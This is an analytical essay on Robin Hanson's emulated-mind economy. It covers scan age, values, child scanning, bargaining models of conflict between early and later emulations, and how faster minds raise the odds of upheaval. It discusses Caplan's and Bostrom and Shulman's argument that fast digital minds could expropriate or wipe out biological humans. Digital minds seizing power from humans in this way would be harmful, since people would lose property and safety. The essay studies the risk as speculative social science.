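Storage is cheap enough in Hanson's scenario that emulations could save a copy of themselves every five subjective minutes, so an early clan would always have a fresh copy of its founder to retrain. At a thousand times human speed, twenty subjective years of retraining would take a week, so a rival's lead in training would be worth very little. On hardware limited to five times human speed, however, that lead would last four years.

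A saved copy can undo anything that happened after the scan. It cannot change the person who was scanned.

| What holds the early emulation back | What a saved copy can do |
|---|---|
| Out-of-date job skills | Removes the problem, after retraining |
| Inflexibility from long life as an emulation | Removes the problem |
| Age or brain damage at the time of the scan | Nothing |
| A childhood spent before emulation | Nothing, unless the founder was scanned as a child |
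| Less talent, or the wrong temperament | Nothing |
| Errors in the scan | Little, unless the clan kept the raw images and can build a better model from them |

The founder's age at the scan could therefore matter for as long as the clan exists. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers and later ones to be of young people who learn more easily. A clan founded by a woman scanned at 50 can restart her many times, but only from that age. At a decline of 0.02 standard deviations a year from age 25, her fluid ability at 50 is half a standard deviation lower than it was at 25. Hanson told the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he is already too old to have a chance of starting one of the successful clans.

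If a rich, established clan bought rights in the scans of better-suited people, it could live on what their copies earned. The copies' advantages would then raise the clan's income, so newcomers gain most from being better suited when they own themselves.

### The values of a poorer society

Early emulations would also differ from later ones in their idea of a good life. In the *Introduction* to his book, Hanson writes that in surveys of national values, people in rich countries put more weight on individualism, tolerance, leisure and self-direction, while people in poor countries put more on conformity, religion, marriage, hard work and trust in authority.

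He traces the pattern to prehistory, when humans evolved as foragers who shared food and disliked anyone who gave orders. Farming required behaviour that felt wrong to them, such as long hours of dull work and obedience to superiors, and farming societies enforced it through religion and pressure to conform. This worked because people were poor and feared the consequences of disobeying. As industry made people rich, the fear weakened and they drifted back towards foragers' values.

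Emulations living near subsistence would have reason to be afraid again. Hanson therefore expects them to value honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work more than we do, and to value travel, leisure, variety and consensus less. But he expects their attitudes to sex to stay closer to those of foragers.

The argument is speculative, and its weakest step is the comparison between two kinds of poverty. Poor farmers feared hunger and disease, but a poor emulation would live in a pleasant virtual world without either, and McCluskey thinks one could just as fairly call it rich with high living expenses. It would still need to make its next rent payment to keep its hardware, which might be frightening enough to have the same effect. Selection supports the same conclusion and does not depend on fear, since employers who want tireless workers will copy people who already think that work comes first.

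If Hanson is right, the difference in values would follow the difference in wealth. Early emulations with investments could keep living as people in rich countries do now, while later ones could not afford to. A limit on working hours would seem humane to the first group but might leave the second earning too little to keep running. The two groups could disagree just as sharply over ending spurs, or over whether emulations that can support themselves owe help to one that no longer can. The divisions Hanson expects in emulation society include age, wealth, speed and whether an emulation remembers the human era.

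Knowing where one's values came from may not lessen the disagreement. In *Book Review*, Alexander grants that his values are provincial and arbitrary, but asks whether he may still defend them whatever the consequences. A later emulation could ask the same question about its own values.

### The dispute over scanning children

If minds do become less flexible with age, young ones will be in demand in the emulation economy, and Hanson assumes that at least dozens of human children would be scanned to supply them.

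McCluskey doubts that the law would allow it. Because scanning destroys the brain, he expects almost every country to treat scanning a healthy person as murder. Emulations would outnumber biological humans, but he does not think this would give them control of human law. Farmers also came to outnumber hunter-gatherers, but did not interfere much in how hunter-gatherers governed themselves. Emulations also might not want the law changed. Some would gain from new arrivals and others would lose, so he expects them to split into interest groups, much as humans do over immigration. Human legislatures are also so slow that fast emulations could experience millennia before most countries acted.

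Hanson, in *How Culturally Plastic?*, accepts that farmers left foragers' internal affairs alone, but argues that the new era always won when an older era's values obstructed one of its key activities. The economy would need only a few scans, and people differ so much that some would agree to be scanned. If most places banned the practice and a few allowed it, those few would quickly dominate, provided that it brought "huge productivity advantages". Other places would expect this and give in. Only worldwide coordination could prevent it.

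The word "huge" matters because with a smaller advantage, the permissive places might not catch up before the era ends. Suppose they start with 1% of world output, while output elsewhere doubles every month. They would need 6.6 extra doublings to catch up. If better workers made their economies grow 10% faster, this would take 66 months. To catch up within the two years that the era might last, they would have to grow about 28% faster.

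Scanning children seems unlikely to add much over scanning consenting adults of 20, whose fluid ability is already near its peak. A child scanned at 10 would gain another ten years, out of a useful career of about a hundred, and would spend its adolescence among emulations. Unless those years matter enormously, Hanson's reply makes a stronger case for scanning young adults than for scanning children. McCluskey arrives at a similar age by imagining a small country, such as Panama or Liberia, that takes corporate money to permit scanning. He doubts that it would at first allow scanning much below the age of 16.

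But permissive places might not have to dominate anyone. Once one country had scanned a few dozen children, employers elsewhere could license copies even if their own countries still banned scanning. The dispute would then be over whether to admit the copies, with employers in favor and older emulations who stood to lose their jobs opposed. This is McCluskey's immigration dispute, and a smaller productivity gain than domination would require could decide it, because firms that hired the young copies would undercut firms that did not.

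McCluskey and Hanson disagree less about the outcome than about the law. McCluskey considers several other ways young emulations could arise, including scans of aborted fetuses, of frozen children, and of children in countries where nobody enforces the law. Few frozen children would be available, since Alcor, a large cryonics organisation, seemed in 2016 to have preserved only one person under 21. Emulating embryos would avoid scanning children at all. McCluskey guesses that modelling their growth would be two to five times as hard as ordinary emulation, and small errors could build up over many cell divisions. Hanson agrees that embryo emulation would settle the dispute if it were easy, but does not feel able to assume that it will be. McCluskey gives most of his routes roughly even odds and concludes that young emulations probably will exist, which he calls "bad news" for people like him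 who hope to upload as adults and earn a living.

### How far culture can bend

A broader objection behind this dispute is that people would refuse to live as Hanson describes. Hanson quotes the critic Steven Poole, who would regard an offer to upload his mind and destroy his body as a threat of murder. Poole expects the first emulations to feel much the same about being copied and deleted, since they would have ordinary human minds. Many of Hanson's social predictions would then fail.

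Hanson uses history to argue that emulations could adapt to their new world. Foragers would have found farming life repugnant, and cities, schooling and elections would have shocked medieval farmers, yet people made the first change within tens of thousands of years and the second within a few centuries. Typical emulations would have thousands of subjective years to adapt. He adds that anthropologists tend to think culture is very flexible. He is less sure about biological humans, who would experience only a few years of the new era.

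His examples do not show that the same people changed their minds. By his own account, farming spread partly because farmers were better at war, and industrial habits took hold over many generations of children who grew up with them. The number of new childhoods may therefore matter more than the number of subjective years. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed could fit forty 25-year generations into one calendar year. But a clan that keeps restarting its founder from the same saved copy goes through no new generations. Each restart restores both her flexibility and the opinions she held on the day of her scan.

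Poole could therefore be right about most early emulations while Hanson is right about the society around them. A few volunteers who felt no horror at being copied and ended could supply most of the workforce, and any children raised among them would find the practice ordinary. People who remembered the human era could keep their views, but they would be a small minority who owned much of the property and did less and less of the work.

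## When newcomers gain by overturning the arrangement

When a minority owns most of the property, the people who do most of the work have a reason to change who owns it. Whether newcomers try depends on what they receive under the present arrangement and what they could win by overturning it. The lead held by earlier arrivals can keep the newcomers' share small for a long time, even as the newcomers' skill and growing numbers increase what they could take. Conflict is most likely when the newcomers' share falls far behind their productivity and power.

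### Competition, politics and violence

Newcomers can compete with incumbents in the market, challenge them in politics or attack them.

Market competition destroys little. If a later emulation charges less to prepare tax returns and takes an early emulation's clients, the early emulation loses income but keeps her investments. Because incumbents keep what they own, competition may also change little. If they own the hardware that emulations run on, newcomers could win every job and still pay most of their wages to them as rent.

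Newcomers can use politics to challenge the property itself, through taxes, inheritance law or votes for copies. But political power comes with holding posts, and the number of posts hardly grows. Rothschild's *Inter-Elite Competition and Institutional Destruction* quotes the anthropologist Peter Turchin, who argues that when too many people want a limited number of powerful positions, some of those who miss out become "counter-elites" and turn to radical movements. If the emulation population doubled every month, a legislature of fixed size would have about four thousand times as many people per seat after a year. Incumbents who never died would also leave few vacancies. Rothschild adds that people now find status in fields that did not exist twenty years ago, such as podcasting. Newcomers might likewise found their own firms and cities instead of fighting over old posts, if they could get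 the hardware.

Violence risks the most, including the newcomers' lives and the machines that both sides run on.

### What each side could expect from a fight

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a simple model of two states dividing territory, which also fits incumbents and newcomers. Call everything in dispute 1. Newcomers receive a share s. If they fight, they win everything with probability p and otherwise lose everything, and the fighting destroys a fraction d. On average, they gain by fighting when

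p(1 − d) > s

Suppose p is 0.4 and d is 0.2. Newcomers can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from a fight, and incumbents 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Both sides therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives newcomers between 0.32 and 0.52. If early property rules have locked the newcomers in at 0.1, they can more than triple their expected share by fighting.

The formula does not include productivity, so newcomers who do nine-tenths of the work are dangerous only if they can use that to improve their chance of winning. They could strike, but emulations living near subsistence could not pay their hardware rent for long without wages, and employers might replace them with saved copies. Newcomers who run the power grid or guard the data centres would have a much better chance.

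Politics usually wastes less than fighting, so it can be worth trying with a smaller chance of success. If a campaign wasted only 2% of what was at stake and the winner took the rest, newcomers with a 20% chance of winning would gain by trying whenever they held less than 19.6% of the total. Losers of real elections seldom lose everything, which makes trying more attractive. Newcomers should therefore prefer politics to violence wherever the law gives them a real chance.

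### Why a deal may still fail

Since fighting destroys part of the prize, some peaceful division always leaves both sides better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders would ever fail to agree on one. In his example, two sides can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. A fight is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. But if each side is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can give both sides that much.

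Rational opponents can disagree like this when each knows something the other does not. Truthful claims may not be believed, because both sides gain by exaggerating their strength. Emulations could also easily hide their strength. Incumbents might not know how many saved copies the newcomers could start, or which guards would change sides.

Incumbents might then knowingly risk a fight. Suppose they don't know whether the newcomers' chance of winning is 0.4 or 0.7, and a fight would still destroy a fifth of everything. Offering the newcomers 0.56 of the total would satisfy them in either case and leave the incumbents with 0.44. Offering 0.32 would leave the incumbents with 0.68 if the newcomers are weak, but would start a fight worth only 0.24 to the incumbents if the newcomers are strong. The low offer is better on average if the incumbents think the newcomers are more than about 45% likely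 to be weak, so they might accept a risk of a fight as high as about 55%.

Powell doubts that hidden strength explains long wars, since after a few years of fighting each side knows what the other can do. Copying might also reduce uncertainty about an opponent, because a clan of copies with members on both sides would know a great deal about how its opponents think, though not how many machines they have.

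Some prizes are hard to divide, such as a throne, or the power to switch off a data centre that both sides use. Fearon thinks this seldom causes war by itself, because the sides can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell points out that a lottery with the same odds as a war is better for both sides. In the earlier example, the lottery would be worth 0.4 to newcomers and 0.6 to incumbents, while war would be worth 0.32 and 0.48. But whoever loses the lottery can still start the war.

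### When the newcomers are getting stronger

Powell calls this a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but they cannot rely on each other to keep it. The problem is worst when one side is growing stronger, as newcomers would be if they were multiplying and learning.

Suppose there are two periods, each with one unit to divide. The newcomers' chance of winning a fight rises from 0.1 in the first period to 0.6 in the second. A fight still destroys a fifth of everything, and whoever wins a fight in the first period keeps what remains in both periods. The newcomers cannot commit to a future division.

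If the incumbents attack at once, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they wait, they can have at most 1 in the first period. In the second, the newcomers can demand so much that the incumbents get no more than a fight would give them, which is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.32, so the incumbents attack at once.

Both sides would do better if the incumbents kept 0.8 in each period. The incumbents would get 1.6 in total instead of 1.44, and the newcomers would get 0.4 instead of 0.16. But once the newcomers were strong, they could expect 0.48 from a fight in the second period alone, so nobody would believe their promise to accept 0.2.

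The result also depends on which side proposes the division. In Fearon's model, as in this example, it is the side getting stronger, while in Powell's it is the side getting weaker. Under Powell's model, the incumbents could offer the newcomers 0.48 in the second period and keep 0.52. Waiting would then be worth up to 1.52 to the incumbents, so they would not attack. They would attack only if they expected the newcomers' chance of winning to rise above 0.7, compared with 0.45 in Fearon's model.

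Powell also works out what happens over many periods when both sides care almost as much about the future as the present. The weakening side is then sure to attack if

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning from one period to the next. If a fight destroys a fifth of everything, Δ has to be more than 0.25. If it destroys half or more, no rise is large enough. Slow changes are safer because the two sides can keep adjusting the division, so the speed of emulations affects how often dangerous moments arise.

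In Fearon's account, the incumbents fear the peace they would have to accept later, and need not expect the newcomers ever to attack them. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders risked war in 1914 partly because they feared the growth of Russian military power. Fearon adds that a rising side may prefer to give up some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. In his version of the example, newcomers could do this by limiting their copying enough to keep their chance at 0.45, if the incumbents could check that they had.

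### How incumbents could defend their position without force

Incumbents often have easier ways to defend their position than war. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups lobby for privileges that help them and harm everyone else. Econlib gives the example of steel producers who obtain limits on imported steel. Everyone who uses steel pays more, and other industries then organise to get the same protection.

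Olson called such groups distributional coalitions. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) lists his claim that they accumulate the longer a society stays stable. Thingfinder (2014) quotes his conclusion that they slow the adoption of new technology and the movement of resources to new uses. Coalitions in a stable emulation society could have subjective centuries to organise, with few deaths to disrupt them.

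Large groups have more reason to avoid harmful rules, because they bear more of the damage. A clan with a thousandth of the economy would bear only a thousandth of the cost of a bad rule, so it could profit even if the rule cost society several hundred times what the clan gained. A clan with a third of the economy would profit only if the total cost was less than three times its own gain. A society with a few enormous clans might therefore have fewer wasteful rules than one with thousands of small ones.

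Workers can also protect themselves inside a firm. Lindbeck and Snower (2000), in *Insiders versus Outsiders*, start from the cost of replacing an employee, which includes hiring, training and perhaps severance pay. If replacing her would cost half a year's wages and her successor would stay for ten years, she can demand about 5% higher wages than an equally good outsider. Employees can also raise this cost. They can refuse to cooperate with, or harass, anyone who undercuts them, especially in teams, and they can vote for laws that make firing harder. They may push for higher starting wages so that employers hire fewer people who could later compete with them.

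Copying would weaken several of these methods. An employer with one trained emulation could copy it instead of training another, and an employer whose team shunned newcomers could start a new team. Emulated workers would therefore depend more on law, such as limits on copying or occupational licences that existing practitioners control. McCluskey's review of *The Age of Em* reports that emulations in Hanson's scenario could restrain wage competition somewhat, though less than they would like.

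Incumbents would disagree about which rules to support. A limit on copying protects wages, but hardware owners would prefer to let newcomers multiply and charge them rent. *Institutions, Factor Prices and Taxation* (Acemoglu 2010) describes how groups with political power take resources from workers and entrepreneurs by creating barriers to entry or manipulating input prices. Owners of data centres could do this by blocking new construction to keep rents high. That would hurt early emulations who lived on wages as much as later ones.

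In Lindbeck and Snower's account, new employees gain the same protection as other employees once they have stayed long enough. But employers may dismiss them before that happens, which Lindbeck and Snower call churning. Spurs, the short-lived copies in Hanson's scenario, would be an extreme case, because none would stay long enough to gain any protection. A clan that earned its living by making spurs could not wait for its members to gain protection, so it would have more reason to challenge the rules.

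### Evidence from wars between settlers and migrants

One comparison is with conflicts between a region's established inhabitants and later migrants. In *Sons of the Soil, Migrants, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2011) examined 139 civil wars between 1945 and 2008. In 31 of them, a regional minority that considered itself indigenous came into conflict with people who had moved there from elsewhere in the country within the previous generation. These wars lasted an estimated median of 15.1 years, compared with 7.1 for other civil wars, but killed fewer people, with a median of 11,000 compared with 20,000.

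The rebels usually came from the established group. Fearon and Laitin suggest that migrants rarely rebel because they can go home and lack a rural base where neighbours will hide and support fighters. Another dataset, covering 342 minorities, fits this explanation.

| Type of minority | Share with at least small-scale guerrilla activity since 1980 | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous, with a regional base, competing for land | 46.8% | 49 |
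| Indigenous, with a regional base, not competing for land | 30.4% | 164 |
| Migrated since 1800, with a regional base | 12.5% | 16 |
| Migrated since 1800, without a regional base | 5.7% | 35 |

The percentages are probably too high for minorities in general, because the dataset over-represents groups that seemed to be at risk. Comparing the rows is more useful, although one row contains only 16 groups.

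These established groups held land but usually had little power over the national government. The migrants typically belonged to the country's dominant ethnic group, and the state often took their side. Early emulations who controlled both the wealth and the law would be much stronger than these minorities. The comparison would fit better if the early emulations had lost control of the government but still owned the property.

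Governments might have kept the peace by promising to limit migration or compensate the established group, but Fearon and Laitin argue that such promises were hard to believe. Early migrants make it easier for their friends and relatives to follow, and each arrival weakens the established group's threat to rebel if the government breaks its word. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, migrants used false residence certificates to get around an agreement that reserved opportunities for local people. A limit on copying could fail in a similar way if clans hid copies or forged their records.

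Copying would let newcomer emulations increase their numbers much faster than migrants can. A migrant family may need years to bring over its relatives, but one trained emulation could become a million as soon as someone supplied the hardware. An emulation could also send a copy somewhere safer while another stayed to fight, so the option to leave would not prevent conflict as it does among migrants. But established emulations could copy themselves too, and whoever controlled the hardware could stop newcomers more easily than most governments can stop migration.

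Migration often causes no war. In Catalonia and the Basque Country, local industrialists profited from migrants' labor. Fearon and Laitin credit stronger policing in rich countries with containing violence. Boone (2017) argues in *Sons of the soil conflict in Africa* that migration and scarce land alone cannot explain similar conflicts in sub-Saharan Africa, where land institutions also matter. Rules about who may use hardware could be just as important among emulations.

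In Acharya, Laitin and Zhang's (2017) model, each group can try to absorb the other into its own culture, control the number of migrants, do both, or leave the outcome to the market. The region may end up with either culture or both. Early emulations could likewise try to pass their customs on to newcomers instead of limiting the number of newcomers, but employers would resist if those customs made the newcomers less productive.

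### Evidence from youth bulges

Later emulations would also resemble a youth bulge, an unusually large group of young adults entering a crowded job market. *A Clash of Generations* (Urdal, 2012) reports a study of many countries from 1950 to 2000, counting conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths a year. It measured youth as the share of people aged 15 or over who were 15 to 24. With each extra percentage point in that share, the risk of a new conflict rose by more than 4%. When the share passed 35%, the risk was 150% higher than in countries with an age structure typical of developed countries, where the median share was 15%.

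One explanation is that people in large age groups have worse job prospects, so they give up less by joining a rebellion. They may also resent being shut out of jobs and politics. Both could apply to emulations, since every extra copy of a worker lowers wages.

*Youth Bulges and Civil Conflict* offers stronger evidence that the number of young people itself matters. It uses droughts in people's birth years to isolate differences in the size of age groups in sub-Saharan Africa, and finds that a 1% increase in the number of people aged 15 to 19 raised the likelihood of civil conflict by 2.3 percentage points. *Age structure and political violence* (Weber, 2019) covers 183 countries from 1996 to 2015 and finds that deaths from terrorism and other internal conflict generally fell when a country's youth ratio fell.

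Other results are less consistent. *Youth bulge and civil war* (Yair and Miodownik, 2016) finds that a country's share of young adults helps explain non-ethnic wars but not ethnic ones. Urdal also reports a study of 55 cities in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa that found no general link between large numbers of young men and unrest. Across countries, young men raised the risk of conflict more where fewer of them had secondary education. The number of newcomers seems to matter, but so does what they can expect if they keep the peace.

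The comparison between young people and later emulations is weakest in how long each group might have to wait. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Reassessing the role of youth in armed conflict* points out that youth is a phase everyone passes through. Young people who wait can eventually take over from the old, but later emulations might wait for centuries while the same early emulations kept their property.

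Young people also vary widely in temperament, whereas employers would choose which emulations to copy and would probably avoid rebellious ones. Revolts should therefore be less common among emulations than among young people. But they could be much larger, because copies of the same person may respond alike to the same grievance. If one copy of an engineer found the arrangement intolerable, a million others might reach the same conclusion in the same week.

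### Teams, firms and clans that include both sides

Many emulations would have ties to both incumbents and newcomers. In the earlier example, newcomers had a share of 0.1 and could expect 0.32 from a fight. If they bought stakes in hardware companies and raised their share to 0.3, they would still gain slightly by fighting. But if they also worked in the same teams as incumbents, a fight would break up those teams and destroy more of the economy. If it destroyed 30% instead of 20%, newcomers could expect only 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 from fighting, so they would do better to keep the peace.

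Shared ownership works only if incumbents are willing to sell. Those who own hardware have some reason to sell, because a newcomer with shares in a data centre is less likely to destroy it. Mixed teams would form more easily, since employers would want both the newcomers' skills and the older members' experience. But these teams help only while the two groups need each other. If later copies learned to do the older members' work as well, employers could replace the whole team.

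Clans with both old and young copies could also soften the divide. A young copy might gain as a worker from a tax on old fortunes, but lose as a member of a clan that owned such a fortune. She would also remember the founder's life up to the scan, which would give the older copies more reason to trust her promises. That trust might fade after a few subjective centuries apart, and it would last only if the clan shared its wealth with its younger members.

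Such clans might leave other newcomers worse off. The young copies with the best education and connections would have a stake in the existing arrangement, so clans that arrived late would lose some of their strongest potential allies. The late clans would then be less likely to win, and incumbents could keep the peace while offering them less.

Long experience with each other may also help. Fearon and Laitin count 36 indigenous groups that had serious violence with neighbouring groups after 1980 but no significant rebellion against the state. They suggest that long-standing neighbours may already have ways to settle quarrels before the government takes sides, while migrants sent by the state arrive without them. Mixed teams and firms could give emulations time to develop similar habits, but a population that doubled every month would always be mostly recent arrivals.

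## How fast minds change the odds of upheaval

Even a peace that usually lasts for centuries could fail within months if the people keeping it think a thousand times faster than humans. The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument in his 2016 Econlib review of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*. Hanson hopes that biological humans could live comfortably on their investments, but Caplan objects that emulations would live through millennia in each calendar year. He calculates that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of taking humanity's property, the chance of this happening in one calendar year would be about 40%.

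Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, make the same argument about wars, revolutions and expropriations. If these keep happening at their historical intervals, but with the intervals measured in digital time, someone with a normal human lifespan would have to survive an implausibly large number of them. They conclude that human security would require "ultra-stable peace".

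Caplan's 40% assumes about 100 generations a year. At a thousand times human speed, 25-year generations would pass at a rate of 40 a year, which lowers the annual chance to 18%, or 33% over two years. In a second Econlib (2016) post, Caplan writes that emulations would probably wipe out biological humans within a year. But his figures give less than an even chance, and they are for the loss of property rather than lives. Even so, few people would rely on investments for retirement if they had an 18% chance of losing them each year.

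### The chance of getting through ten years

Suppose upheavals come at random, at an average rate of r per subjective year, and emulations run at s times human speed. The chance of having none in t calendar years is

exp(−r × s × t)

where exp(−x) means 1 divided by e^x, and e is about 2.718. The table uses one upheaval per 200 subjective years and a period of ten calendar years.

| Speed of emulations | Subjective years | Expected upheavals | Chance of none |
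|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 10 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 5 times | 50 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 1,000 times | 10,000 | 50 | practically zero |

The first emulations could run at roughly five times human speed at most, so this danger would be modest at first and grow as hardware improved. At a thousand times human speed, a 90% chance of ten years without an upheaval would require upheavals to occur less than once in about 95,000 subjective years, which is 475 times rarer than the starting assumption. Farming is only about 12,000 years old, so no human society has lasted long enough to demonstrate such a low rate.

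### Which clock upheavals follow

The calculation assumes that the risk of upheaval depends on how much time emulations experience. This makes sense for anything that happens in their minds. Grudges build up, allies fall out, and newcomers replace the people who remember why they signed a treaty. Other causes, such as elections or failed harvests, might follow calendar time. The risk might also depend on how much the economy has grown, since growth changes the balance of power.

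The next table applies each of these clocks to the two calendar years that Hanson thinks the emulation era might last. Each calculation starts from a rate of one upheaval per 200 years in today's world, where the economy doubles every fifteen years.

| What the risk depends on | Amount in two calendar years | Expected upheavals | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 2 years | 0.01 | 99% |
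| Economic doublings, one a month | 24 doublings | 1.8 | 17% |
| Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed | 2,000 years | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |

Physical limits could delay a war, because fighting takes hardware as well as a decision to fight. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects moving goods across a city to seem very slow to emulations running at a thousand times human speed. A two-week sea voyage would feel like 38 years to them. Bostrom and Shulman think rivals may be more likely to race to outgrow each other than to attack immediately, in which case an attack would have to wait until the factories were built.

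Suppose a quarrel takes 200 subjective years on average to become serious, and both sides then need one calendar year to build and move their weapons. At a thousand times human speed, the quarrel becomes serious in about ten weeks, so upheavals come every 1.2 years on average, or about eight in ten years, compared with fifty if there were no delay for weapons. The delay would give biological humans some warning and keep them safe for the first year, but they would have less than a 1% chance of getting through the second. If attackers could seize computers over a network, they might not need that year.

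### What the record of wars can show

Historical data cannot separate subjective time from calendar time, because everyone who has fought a war lived at human speed, but they offer some evidence about the other clocks. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds that the starting dates of wars between states from 1823 to 2003 fit a constant rate per year. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports 95 of these wars, or about one every 1.9 years.

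During the same period, the world's population grew about sixfold, and messages that once took weeks by ship began to arrive in seconds. If more minds or quicker communication automatically caused more wars, the rate of war should have risen. This is only weak evidence against Caplan's argument, since faster messages did not make anybody think faster or tire of a treaty sooner.

Counting time in economic doublings predicts upheaval poorly over longer periods. One upheaval per 200 years in an economy that doubles every fifteen years is one per 13 doublings. Farming economies doubled about every thousand years, so at that rate they should have had one upheaval every 13,000 years, but their kingdoms fell far more often. Rapid growth may still add to the risk by shifting power quickly, but it cannot be the only thing that determines how often upheavals happen.

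The war data also allow a rough check on the figure of 200 years. Among the 51 wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, wars at least ten times as deadly as a given threshold are about 30% as common as wars above that threshold. If that pattern holds for the very largest wars, one with at least ten million battle deaths should occur about every 165 years, so an upheaval every 200 years is close to the rate of world wars. But many people keep their property through a world war, and some countries have had several revolutions or expropriations in a single century, which a count of wars between states leaves out. The yearly risk for a particular owner could therefore be well above or below one in 200.

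Researchers still disagree about whether the world has recently become more peaceful. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) leaves open whether a "long peace" began at an identifiable date, and how precisely that date could be estimated. In *Pi-Change* (2026), researchers set an algorithm in advance to treat the two world wars as likely turning points, and it found two main breaks in the record of combat deaths. They think this supports the view that large wars have become less deadly over the past 80 years.

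Wars could become less deadly without becoming less frequent. Even if world wars still happened once every 200 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 80 years would be 67%, so 80 years without one is weak evidence about whether the rate has fallen by half, let alone by a factor of 475. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience 80 years in 29 days.

The speed of emulations also affects how long a conflict would last. *Escalation dynamics* covers 299 civil wars with a total of 1,714 years of fighting, an average of 5.7 years each. If the length of a war depends on how long people can bear it, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would finish an average one in about two days, perhaps before a human government had met to discuss it. If it depends on supplies and repairs, the war might feel to them like thousands of years, which would give both sides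 a strong reason to settle.

### Hanson's reply, and the case for stable institutions

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Caplan had misread "a reasonable hope" as a promise, and that he himself could say little about what would happen after the year or two of the emulation era. Even an era that short offers little protection if upheavals occur on average once per 200 subjective years, because the chance of getting through even one calendar year without one is then 0.7%.

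Caplan asked Hanson whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why. Hanson's later summary of the dispute, *Caplan Debate Status*, lists Caplan's main points as the growth rate and the claim that emulations would be docile slaves, and does not return to this argument. In his book, Hanson accepts part of it, since he expects instability in emulation society to limit how long biological humans and slow, retired emulations survive. The two economists seem to agree about how the danger would arise but disagree about its size.

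Some features of emulation society might lower the rate of upheaval. Hanson expects most working emulations to be subjectively 50 or older, and older people are generally less inclined to fight. He also expects poverty to make war more likely, and large cities to have fewer small wars but more big ones, so the overall effect is unclear.

Caplan doubts that the danger would arise, because he thinks employers would select emulations for docility. His 40% figure assumes Hanson's picture, in which emulations have ordinary human minds. In a shorter Econlib summary, he adds that such emulations would develop a separate identity within a few of their own generations, so the risk would rise over time. Docility would make spontaneous revolts rarer but would do less to prevent a coup, because docile soldiers might also obey anyone who ordered them to seize property.

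A more promising reply is that digital institutions could be far more stable than human ones. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that software could enforce treaties and constitutions permanently. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that death would no longer remove established values and rulers. Holden Karnofsky has argued that digital societies could remain stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy".

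Ten calendar years of peace at a thousand times human speed would require only 10,000 subjective years of stability, so the reply can be right here even if Karnofsky's larger claim is wrong. The reply also changes the calculation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the institutions are very stable, with one upheaval every million subjective years, and an 80% chance that they have one every 200. The chance of ten quiet calendar years is then about 20%, almost all of it from the stable case. Putting the average of the two rates into the formula would wrongly give a chance of almost zero.

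After one calendar year without upheaval, an observer could be 97% confident that the institutions were stable, since unstable ones would almost certainly have failed by then. Biological humans would find out quickly whether their investments were safe, but they would have little time to act if they were not. People would therefore have to do most of the work of stabilizing institutions before emulations became fast.

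### When groups live at different speeds

An upheaval every 200 subjective years would not seem unusual to a fast emulation. The people in danger are those who live more slowly than most emulations. If the typical emulation ran at a thousand times human speed, someone living at human speed would face five upheavals every year.

This makes it hard for early emulations with savings to choose how fast to run. Since running costs are proportional to speed, a fixed sum buys about the same number of subjective years at any speed. Suppose one early emulation has enough money for a hundred subjective years. At a thousand times human speed, she would use it up in 37 days, with a 61% chance of meeting no upheaval. At human speed, the money would last a hundred calendar years and her investments would have time to grow, but she would have to keep her property through about 500 upheavals. Running slowly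 is better only if property is very secure, so slow emulations and biological humans share an interest in strong property law.

Slow emulations would also fall behind at work. Hanson expects speeds to cluster into classes about eight times apart, with faster emulations having higher status. He expects emulations slower than a thousand times human speed to see their jobs change during their careers. If the economy doubled every month, an emulation one class below that, at 125 times human speed, would have about ten subjective years per doubling to learn new methods. An emulation two classes further down, at about twice human speed, would have two months. An early emulation that slowed down to save money would find it hard to return to work.

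Fast and slow minds would both find it hard to negotiate with each other. While a biological negotiator slept for eight hours, a team running at a thousand times human speed would have 11 months to study her last offer, argue about it and perhaps replace its own leader. The fast side could run one envoy at human speed for a thousandth of what it costs to run him at full speed, but the people he represented would keep changing their minds during the talks. The slow side could hire a fast agent, but she would live 83 subjective years between monthly meetings with her client. Restarting her from a saved copy after each meeting would keep her loyal, though she would forget whatever she had learned since the copy was made.

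Fast emulations would find it easier to make deals with each other. In the earlier example from Powell's model, an attack was certain if one side's chance of winning rose by more than 0.25 between agreements. Suppose that chance rises from 0.1 to 0.6 over a calendar year. It would rise by only about 0.001 between agreements if emulations revised theirs every day, but by 0.5, twice the threshold, if biological humans could manage only one revision a year. Speed might therefore make peace more secure among fast emulations and less secure between them and everyone else.

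Elections and courts also follow calendar time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours about AI and coups, Shulman suggests that if technological change became ten or a hundred times faster, countries might need more frequent elections and very rapid judicial review. If elections were held every four calendar years, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience 4,000 years between them. Holding elections every four subjective years would mean voting every 35 hours, too often for biological voters to follow a campaign. Hanson thinks weighting votes by speed might be feasible with intrusive monitoring, but each fast emulation would then outvote hundreds of people living at human speed.

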